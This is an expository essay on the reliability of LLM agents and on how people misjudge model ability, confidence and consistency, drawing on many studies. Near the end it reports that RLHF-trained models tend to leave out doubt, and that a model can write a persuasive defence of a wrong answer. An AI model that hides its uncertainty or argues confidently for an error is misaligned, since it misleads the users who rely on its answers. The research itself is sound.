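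Someone who knew only that an agent's average success rate was 80% might calculate 0.8⁵ and expect five successes in a row 33% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that this figure is a minimum. If success probabilities differ between tasks, the true pass^k is higher, as it is for agent A.

Real models with similar averages can differ almost as much as these two. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or giving an employee access to a program, and ran each task 20 times. Another language model played the customer or employee, and software checked whether the company's final records were exactly right. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

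| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with 20 successes | Tasks with 1 to 19 | Tasks with none | Share of all successes that came from 20-out-of-20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 78% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra behaves rather like agent A. If a user sees it complete one of these tasks, there is a 78% chance that it completed that task in every run. For Kimi-K3, which has nearly the same average, the chance is only 23%. A user who has seen each model succeed once cannot detect this difference from those successes.

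A score of 20 out of 20 doesn't prove that a model will always succeed. A model that succeeds 97% of the time would get that score more than half the time. The simulated customers also worded their replies differently from run to run. This makes the test more realistic, since real customers don't follow a script, but it also means that some of the variation in the figures came from the conversation and not from the agent's non-determinism.

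### What ten runs can establish

Testers never know p for a real task, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimate is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. This equals C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the tester wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one avoids both failures, so the standard estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17% instead. That calculation assumes that 0.8 is the true success probability. It is equivalent to drawing a run at random eight times and putting it back each time, so the same success can count more than once. In the standard estimate, each run can appear only once in a group, so a group of eight successes must include every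 successful run.

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's success probability is 80%, that chance is 17%. The standard estimate is unbiased, which means only that it is right on average. If testers repeated the ten-run test many times on such an agent, they would get 0 in 32% of the tests, 2.2% in 30%, 20% in 27% and 100% in 11%, for an average of 17%. The simpler calculation would average 29%, because a lucky test raises the eighth power of the success rate by more than an unlucky one lowers it. Li and colleagues nevertheless prefer the simpler calculation, because the standard estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes and so can't distinguish between models on hard tasks.

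Neither method is precise with so few runs. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a success probability from about 49% to 94% (a 95% confidence interval), and so with a pass^8 from under 1% to 63%. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of task and simulated personality. When checking refund eligibility, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs, depending on the personality. Fifteen successes (94%) gave a pass^8 of 50%, and 14 (88%) gave 23%, so a single extra failure cut the estimate by more than half.

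Both calculations also assume that one run doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Once an agent has cancelled an order, someone must restore it before the agent can be tested on that task again.

Even people trained in statistics put too much trust in small samples. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, and to estimate how likely a repeat with 10 new people was to be significant. The typical answer was 85%. Tversky and Kahneman calculated that a reasonable answer was about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%. They concluded that people expect a small sample to resemble the whole population almost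 as closely as a large one does.

Someone with this belief who sees a chatbot answer correctly three times will probably feel certain that the fourth answer will be correct too. If every success probability was equally likely beforehand, as assumed at the start of this section, three successes in a row raise the chance of a fourth to 80%. It takes 18 successes in a row to raise the chance of another to 95%.

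### Agents that operate a computer

Some agents use ordinary software as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran such agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%.

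They also ran three models three times on each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of runs, and in all three runs on 61% of tasks (its pass^3). If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only 35% of tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated on certain tasks. The chance that the next two runs both succeed after one success is pass^3 divided by the average success rate, which was 87% for Claude, 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi 2.5.

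More recent agents do much better on this benchmark. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best ones exceeded 85% on a verified version of OSWorld, while people scored 72% on the original. The hold rate can't be lower than the average success rate, so a success by one of these agents is a fairly good sign that it will succeed again on the same task. On OSWorld 2.0, whose longer tasks typically take a person about 1.6 hours, the best agent completed only 20.6%.

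An average score can also stay the same while the results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 interface tasks twice and scored 52.5% both times. Yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time, with as many new failures as new successes. The model failed about one in six of the tasks it had completed the first time.

Demonstrations make this worse because people tend to show a run that worked. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks that had recorded scores. When results changed, recorded successes tended to be better than the new runs and recorded failures tended to be worse, but these effects cancelled out across all tasks. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in five new runs, only 12 passed all five.

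Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the decoder's random choices from three smaller models by using greedy decoding, and also removed the effect of batch size. All three models still failed at some tasks that they had completed in another run. The share of tasks with three successes rose by about five percentage points for two of the models but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. The computer also varies between runs. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) lists slow screen updates, leftover selections and unexpected dialog boxes among the causes of inconsistent results, and reports that between 12% and 20% of desktop tasks switched between a zero and a positive score over three runs.

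Unclear instructions mattered more for the stronger models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state exactly what the checking software tested for. The share of tasks with three successes rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude. Some of the apparent inconsistency had come from agents interpreting a vague request in different reasonable ways when the software accepted only one.

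An agent may also leave out a step in one run that it carries out in another. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models three times on each of 73 simulated aircraft emergencies. For ten of the models, more than half of the required steps left out of a failed run appeared in at least one of the other two runs. The models could evidently perform those steps, but a pilot couldn't have counted on them to do so.

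### The same request in other words

Users rarely repeat a prompt exactly, so a model that succeeds with one wording also has to succeed with others. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with IFEval, a benchmark of requests that software can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. The paper added nine variants of each of the benchmark's 541 requests. Three rephrased the request, three added an instruction that didn't conflict with the original, and three changed the requirement slightly or moved it to a different task. Unlike pass^10, which repeats one prompt, the paper's reliable@10 measure counts a request only if the model passes on all ten versions.

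GPT-5 did best of the 46 models, with 95.9% on the original requests and a reliable@10 of 78.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored 61.6% and 27.9%. The models' ranking also differed between the two measures. Google's Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the open models on the original requests but seventh on reliable@10.

Only part of GPT-5's drop was due to wording. When the test included only the original request and its three rephrasings, GPT-5 passed all four versions in 90.4% of cases, about five points below its score on the originals. The rest of the drop came from versions that asked for something slightly different. Some of the five-point drop may itself be ordinary variation between runs. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding by default to limit this variation, but OpenAI requires a temperature of 1 for GPT-5, according to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. The models are more than a year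 old, and newer ones may well do better.

In a pilot experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. Few people would think to check whether such a small change would make a human writer fail.

### People are inconsistent too

Experts also contradict themselves, as the software developers and pathologists in the previous section did. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman reports that experienced radiologists contradict themselves 20% of the time when they judge the same chest X-ray as normal or abnormal twice. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Robert Hodgson served judges three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three within a single medal category.

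Fingerprint examiners may be the best comparison, because their decisions are closer to a simple yes or no. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that each had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. These rates are close to the hold rates of the better agents, but they measure agreement with an earlier decision, right or wrong, while the agents' rates measure success. The tasks are also very different, so the rates can't show whether examiners or agents are more consistent.

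The pattern of inconsistency may matter more than the amount. Most examiners who changed their minds switched to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer. Examiners were also less consistent on comparisons they had rated as difficult, so a court or colleague could have asked them which decisions to double-check. Gemini's contradictory answers about the car wash, by contrast, recommended opposite actions and sounded equally sure.

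People also learn by doing. An analyst who has reconciled the accounts once remembers how, so the first success is evidence that a second is likely and also makes it more likely. A language model doesn't change between runs, and unless the product stores notes from earlier work, each run starts from the same point. Notes don't always help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents a plan drawn from their own earlier runs, along with the clearer instructions, and then refined the plan once. GPT-5's share of tasks with three successes rose from 58% to 65%, and Kimi's from 38% to 42%. Claude's fell from 67% to 63% with the first plan and recovered to 66% with the second. The researchers had given the system information about which earlier runs had succeeded, which a real product often wouldn't have.

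Inconsistency is easier to test for in AI systems than in people. Ulery and colleagues had to wait months so that the examiners would forget the prints. Few employers could give an analyst the same accounts 20 times, but a company can do this with a model before it lets customers depend on it.

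## Why success on one task misleads about other tasks

A company that has run a model 20 times on the same accounts has a fair idea of how often the model gets those accounts right. Its customers will ask the model about other accounts, and about payroll and pension rules that nobody tested. They have to guess how well it will do from the answers they have already seen. Such guesses usually work with people, because an analyst who can reconcile messy accounts can almost certainly add a column of figures. They work with a language model only if its abilities go together in the way people expect.

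### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, expressed these guesses mathematically. For a model f, b(x | x′, f) is the probability a user assigns to the model getting a new question x right, after seeing how it answered another question x′. They call this the human generalization function. If x and x′ seem unrelated, the user's opinion about x doesn't change.

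People use a model on the questions they think it can answer, so its results in practice depend on their beliefs as well as its ability. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who tries both might correctly conclude that the first can only do arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second can do all of mathematics.

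Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all ten correctly. The user gives the second model all thirty, and it answers ten of them wrongly. If the user gains G from each right answer and loses L from each wrong one, the first model is worth 10G and the second 20G − 10L. The user is therefore worse off with the better model whenever L is greater than G.

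The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 judgements.

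They then tested how well software could predict which answers would change people's minds. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it could tell which was which about 81% of the time, which suggests that people generalize in fairly regular ways. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 0.46 chance of a change of mind after a wrong answer and a 0.32 chance after a right one. People tend to doubt a colleague who gets something elementary wrong, and BERT predicted a similar reaction to a wrong answer to a basic question about colour. It would often change people's minds about whether the same respondent could answer a complex chemistry question, while a right answer seldom would.

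Seeing an AI system succeed on one task can mislead people about how it will do on another. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed. The model also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but couldn't tell which of two short stories described a clearly wrong act.

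Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well people's beliefs, as predicted by BERT, matched the models' actual answers. If b is the predicted belief that a model will answer a question correctly, the score is b when the model gets it right and α(1 − b) when it gets it wrong. The weight α is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one (L/G in the notation used for the reliance threshold), so each value of α corresponds to a threshold of α/(1 + α). GPT-4 had the best score at a threshold of 50% (0.569) but the worst at 99% (0.379). They conclude that large models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

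The evidence for that reversal is weak. At 99%, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and at 90% GPT-4 was still the best. The scores also come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap of 0.013 could be noise.

The low scores of all the models seem more important. At 99%, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to the average probability of error that people would assign to questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means that they would give the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones would make far fewer errors on these questions, but the study can't show whether people would be any better at predicting which questions those models get wrong.

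### One ability or several

Examiners often analyse test results with item response theory, which assumes that a person's score on a set of questions depends on the person's ability minus the difficulty of the set. Software can estimate both from many people's scores. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict a partner's scores, then used the theory to estimate how much ability they thought the partner had.

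In one study, 203 participants each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. Two thirds then learned the true scores. Those who never received feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced this difference, but even after many sets, people still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate human partners.

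Participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their predictions better than one with a single overall ability. But both before and after feedback, they expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar for AIs and people. When the less accurate AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low.

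Kelly and colleagues picked language models topic by topic so that the AI's accuracy would match the human partners'. The experiment therefore shows that people are slow to give up the idea of a single machine intelligence, but not whether that idea is wrong for a real model.

Models that do better than others on one task often do better on other tasks too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models four exams. The correlation, calculated from their results, between a model's accuracy in English reading comprehension and in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission test, is about 0.8. A user who finds that a model is strong in one subject therefore has some reason to expect it to be strong in another. But this only helps to predict average scores. GPT-5 answered 92% of the SAT mathematics questions correctly, and its good reading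 score doesn't help a user identify which questions it got wrong.

Some of a model's other tendencies carry over between tasks too. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) used 29 models' answers to a risk questionnaire to predict how risky their responses to dilemmas would be. The same relationship loosely predicted the responses of five models released later.

Success on one task can mislead even about closely related tasks. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often made mistakes when they had to recognise, produce or edit examples. A person who can explain what a metaphor is can normally spot one, so a teacher who hears a good definition seldom needs to check further. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) likewise warns researchers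 who use language models to simulate people against assuming that a model that matches human judgements in one experiment will also match them in related ones.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People judge a programmer by how hard the bug was. To judge an AI in the same way, they would need to know which tasks are hard for the AI, and usually they only know which are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people use the human ranking instead. In their model, the difficulty that a person thinks a task has for an AI is

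λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A,

where δ_H is the task's difficulty for humans, δ_A is its real difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. The rest of the person's reasoning can be perfectly sensible, including the extra weight given to hard successes and easy failures, but someone with a high λ has the wrong idea of which tasks are hard.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared adults recruited online with the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. The adults answered 67% correctly on average, and ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. The questions people found hard were not significantly harder for ChatGPT, which got roughly a fifth wrong among both the easy and the hard ones.

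In the first experiment, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on these questions, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who got a question wrong, predictions fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants evidently didn't think of ChatGPT as just another person, but they still expected it to do worse on questions that people find hard, with a drop about half as large. They then saw the person or ChatGPT succeed or fail on another question. As the theory predicts, failures lowered their expectations more when that question was easy for people, and successes raised them more when it was hard.

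Someone who believes that all tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty will find it hard to accept that an AI could be better than people at hard tasks but worse at easy ones. They will reason that an AI that does better on the hard tasks must be more able, and so should do better on the easy ones too. If people reason this way, we should expect them to use the AI for every task or for none.

A second experiment tested this with 117 people, who assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and saw each result. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy half and 23% of the hard half, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would give an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for using only the AI and about 50% for using only humans.

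For some participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared letter by letter as if someone were typing, and the instructions described it in the active voice. By the end, 34% of this group chose the AI for both kinds of question and 55% divided the work correctly. For the others, the researchers presented the AI as a "black box" with no human features. In that group, 15% chose it for both kinds of question and 73% divided the work correctly. Some participants in both groups therefore still overused the AI after 60 rounds of feedback. Dreyfuss and Raux picked the success rates to make this mistake as likely as possible, so the percentages don't measure how common it is elsewhere.

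Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, sometimes misunderstood a question and answered a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current and expectant parents some of these failures. Other parents judged the answers equally useless, but some failures were easier to understand. For instance, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat is useless but related, while advice about baby food is baffling.

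Parents who saw the parenting chatbot Dewey make a baffling mistake lowered their opinion of its performance 80% more than those who saw it make an understandable one. Offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 39% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the second. Yet parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. If a person answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, they would probably be ill or not listening, and it would make sense to expect more bad answers from them. The same mistake by a chatbot may have a much narrower cause.

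### Expecting a model to choose as people would

People make similar assumptions about what an AI would choose when there is no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people to make nine decisions about small sums of money, such as how much to bet or how much to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

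| Decision | People's average choice | People's average prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. Those who gave more to the stranger or took bigger risks expected it to do the same. More experience with AI tools didn't make the predictions noticeably more accurate.

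He and colleagues later asked another 300 people to predict other people's choices instead. These participants projected their own preferences to a similar degree, but their predictions were much more accurate. They gave an average of 20 tokens to the stranger and predicted that others would give 24. It is reasonable to predict other people's choices by assuming they are like oneself, but the same assumption leads to poor predictions about a chatbot.

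The paper also shows how improving an AI could harm its users. Suppose a user must choose a number without knowing the best one, and the loss from an error is its square. A sensible guess leads to an average loss of 1, and finding out more is not worthwhile. The AI always misses by 2.1, but the user thinks it misses by only half that, 1.05, and so expects delegation to lead to a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10. That is more than 1, so the user guesses instead. An improved AI misses by 1.9. The user now expects a loss of 0.95², or about 0.90, and delegates. The actual loss is 1.9², or 3.61, so the improvement has raised the user's average loss from 1 to 3.61.

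GPT-4o had to choose without reasoning first, and newer models may choose differently. He and colleagues think the gap between average predictions and actual choices may shrink as models change. But they expect people to keep projecting their own preferences, because people who want different things will still make different predictions about the same AI.

### Whether people and models find the same things hard

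Projection would do little harm if the same questions were hard for models and people. Li and colleagues compared the two on four exams for which they had data from real students. They ranked the questions by their difficulty for the students, and again by their difficulty for 21 models ranging from Llama-2 7B to GPT-5.

| Exam | Correlation between the two rankings | All questions: share solved by over 90% of models | Hardest third for students: share solved by over 90% of models | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
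|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are weak, and nearly all the models solved many of the questions students found hardest. On the medical exam, those questions were hardly more difficult for the models than the rest. An examinee who answers a very hard medical question has probably mastered the easier material, but a language model may answer it only because the relevant fact was in its training data.

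On the other three exams, difficulty for people did matter, and fewer of the questions people found hardest were easy for the models. The last column shows that the models as a group failed almost none of the questions people found easiest, which is evidence against the idea that machines find hard what people find easy. The human and model rankings differ mainly because so many questions that were hard for people were easy for the models. A single model can still fail an easy question that most others solve, so the low figures don't show that any one model is reliable on easy questions.

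A more recent comparison comes from *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), a set of Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, "advocaat" is a lawyer, an egg liqueur and the surname of a football coach. Van Noord and Voors had three people attempt each of 200 puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of the three succeeded.

| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
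|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the puzzles that no person had solved, but all three models did better on puzzles that more people could solve. Sol failed nearly six times as often on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved as on the 57 that everyone solved. About half of Sol's errors fell in the first group and about one in eight in the second. Someone with time to check only some of its answers would do well to start with the hard puzzles, but would miss a few errors.

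The agreement may be closer on these puzzles than on other tasks, because people and models both found a puzzle easier when its answer was a common word. Medical students and language models, for example, have less in common in how they prepare for an exam.

How hard people find a question therefore seems to be a useful guide to where a model makes more errors, but it doesn't show that the model can be trusted on easy questions. Even on puzzles that everyone solved, Sol scored 95.3%, which is too low for a user who needs to be right 99% of the time.

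### The jagged frontier, then and now

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave this unevenness a popular name. They gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work. The researchers designed another task, which required combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes, so that the model would tend to get it wrong. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Both tasks looked like ordinary consulting work, so the consultants could not tell from the tasks themselves which one the model would help with.

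In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models of the time were generally more accurate on questions that people found easier. But even the largest models made errors on very easy questions, so users could not stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. The paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, also found that newer models evaded fewer questions and gave more wrong answers.

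These results no longer describe the best models, which have improved a great deal but whose abilities are still uneven. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions meant to be trivial for people. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. GPT-4o, from 2024, answered 39.7% correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, the best of the eight models, answered 80.3%.

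Tang based the questions on known weaknesses of language models, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use. The test also has no formal human baseline, but people would probably score below 100%, since more than a quarter of people got the related car wash question wrong.

Tang's results also show that success on one question can reveal little about a similar one. The test has 20 categories of five questions, each category built around one kind of trap. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking got every question right in five categories but only 40% right in two others. Even within a single category, about actions that defeat their own purpose, all eight models always got one question right and always got another wrong.

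## Why confidence, fluency and warmth mislead as signs of accuracy

A user who can't tell how hard a question is for a model may judge the answer by how it reads. This often works with people, because explaining a point of pension law clearly usually takes some knowledge of the subject, and a bluffer risks losing clients. Suppose 90% of accountants who know the answer to a client's question explain it smoothly and confidently, and 30% of those who don't know sound just as good. If half of all accountants know the answer, a smooth, confident explanation raises the chance that the accountant knows it from 50% to 75%.

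Suppose a language model writes equally smooth explanations for 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. Reading one of these explanations should not change how likely the user thinks the answer is to be right. The model produces both kinds in the same way, one probable token after another, and a wrong answer is no harder to generate than a right one. The model also has no reputation to protect. Its developer does, and will lose customers if the model is wrong too often, but those losses depend much more on the model's overall record than on how sure any one wrong answer sounded.

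Training can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Raters who can't check the facts have to rely on confidence, fluency and warmth, as users do. Training then strengthens those cues, whether or not accuracy improves.

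### The model's confidence and the user's

A model's calculations are often a better guide to its accuracy than its prose. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each of the letters A to D a probability of being the next token, and the probability of the letter it picks can serve as a measure of its internal confidence. Chatbot users normally don't see this number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information users get from the text.

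The study used three models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, from 2023, and GPT-4o mini, from 2024. The first two answered exam questions from high school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini whether each answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of its internal confidence.

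In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence on two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. The columns for matched wording come from a later experiment.

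| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's internal confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error: users, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error: users, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination: model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination: users, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
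| Discrimination: users, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

Users given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Users also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do significantly better than the rest.

Two features of the study's design probably enlarged the gap. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 63% of the questions participants saw, compared with 85% of a larger sample of the trivia questions, so people who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. This could explain some of the calibration error, but not why users rated right and wrong answers so similarly. The explanations may also have been more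 one-sided than ordinary chatbot answers, because the researchers gave the model its answer and prompted it to explain that answer.

The paper suggests that something similar happens in normal use. A model's answer becomes part of its input, so the most probable continuation is text that supports the answer. A model that makes an early mistake can therefore generate a persuasive defence of it.

### Longer explanations

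In a second experiment, 179 other people saw responses in which the models had to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. With no explanation, the response was one sentence of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling whether it was right. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence, so "I am sure" often accompanied an answer in which the model had low confidence.

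People seem to have treated length itself as a sign of accuracy. This is reasonable in conversation, since someone who knows little about a subject tends to run out of things to say. But a language model can write another hundred words about almost anything, including an answer it got wrong.

### Matching the words to the confidence

The wording strongly affected people's ratings, which were lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure" and highest for those that began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if a model used each phrase only when its internal confidence justified it.

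To find out, they reanalysed the existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings for "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. As the table shows, users' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, though their discrimination stayed below the models' own.

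The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new users. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20.3 points and discrimination was 65%, which is weaker but still better than with ordinary explanations.

Better judgements of the model did not lead to better answers. Participants gave their own answer to each exam question after seeing the model's, and the two matched 82% of the time. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording didn't help, because people who realised that an answer was doubtful usually had no better one. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert.

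### Why models seldom express doubt

Warnings about uncertainty can only help users if models give them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 exam questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 differently worded prompts. About 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt when the prompt contained only the question, compared with about 65% when it also included an instruction to do so.

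Most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers with a phrase such as "I'm confident" were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure" and 25% for guessing. The confident answers were therefore more likely to be right, but a user who trusted all of them would have been wrong 47% of the time.

A model that leaves out its doubts has much the same effect on users as one that claims to be certain. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. For each question about an obscure capital city, participants saw only the first words of Marvin's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of the openings that expressed certainty, about 10% of those that expressed doubt, and nearly 90% of plain openings such as "The answer is".

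To find out where this reluctance comes from, the researchers compared models at different stages of training. GPT-3 and Llama 2 models trained only to continue text expressed doubt more often than certainty, as did a GPT-3 version also trained on examples of how to follow instructions. The versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt.

Researchers tested a publicly available reward model by giving it questions about capital cities and the opening words of a response, without the answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Since the responses contained no answer, the doubtful openings could not have scored lower for being wrong. A language model trained on these scores would learn to leave out expressions of doubt.

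The reward model had learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. People chose responses that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose confident responses less often than plain ones, so they seem to have disliked hedging without especially liking confidence. Some of them may have had good reason to avoid hedged responses, since a response that expresses doubt is more likely to be wrong. This evidence comes from public datasets and one small reward model, whereas the companies that make the leading chatbots use their own datasets and reward models.

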